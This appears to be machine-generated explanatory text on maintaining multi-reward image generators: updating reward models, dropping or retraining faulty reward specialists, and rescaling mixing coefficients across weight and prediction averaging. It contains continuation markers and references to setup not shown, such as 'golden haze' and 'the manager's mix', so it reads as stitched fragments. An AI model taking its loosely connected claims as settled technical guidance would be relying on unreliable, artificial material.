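Reward models change after release. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates the preference model HPSv3 so that it can also judge images from newer, more capable generators. Its training uses the same kind of projection as gradient surgery to preserve the older model's abilities. The new scores may still have a different spread from the old ones, so a developer who switches should measure the scale of the scores again.

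After a reward is corrected, a sampler can use it for the next image, while averaging requires the developer to retrain the specialist for that reward. Retraining from the base model is safer than continuing from the faulty specialist, because continuing may preserve some of its faults. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging can add new preferences to a model without losing old ones. That is useful when opinions change, but if the old beauty reward favoured golden haze, keeping its specialist in the average would keep some of the haze.

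In the meantime, the developer can drop the faulty specialist and divide its weight among the others. Setting the faulty reward's weight to zero in a preference-conditioned model is less certain to work, because all settings share parameters that were trained partly on that reward. Correcting the model properly requires retraining it, or at least continuing its training with the corrected reward.

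When the base model changes, the developer of a trained method has to retrain every specialist or the whole conditioned model. A sampler can move to the new model without training, though its settings may need adjusting.

Retraining may be unnecessary if only the scale of a reward was wrong. If the beauty specialist was trained on scores twice as large as intended, the developer can correct the manager's mix by halving that specialist's coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 and giving the other 0.1 to the base model, leaving fidelity at 0.8. If the specialists match their tilted targets, raising each of the three distributions to its coefficient and multiplying them gives exactly the intended target. The correction adds no computation with weight averaging, because the base model is an adapter of zeros, but prediction averaging has to run the base model as well. ParetoSlider wouldn't need the correction,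 since its training standardises each reward separately.
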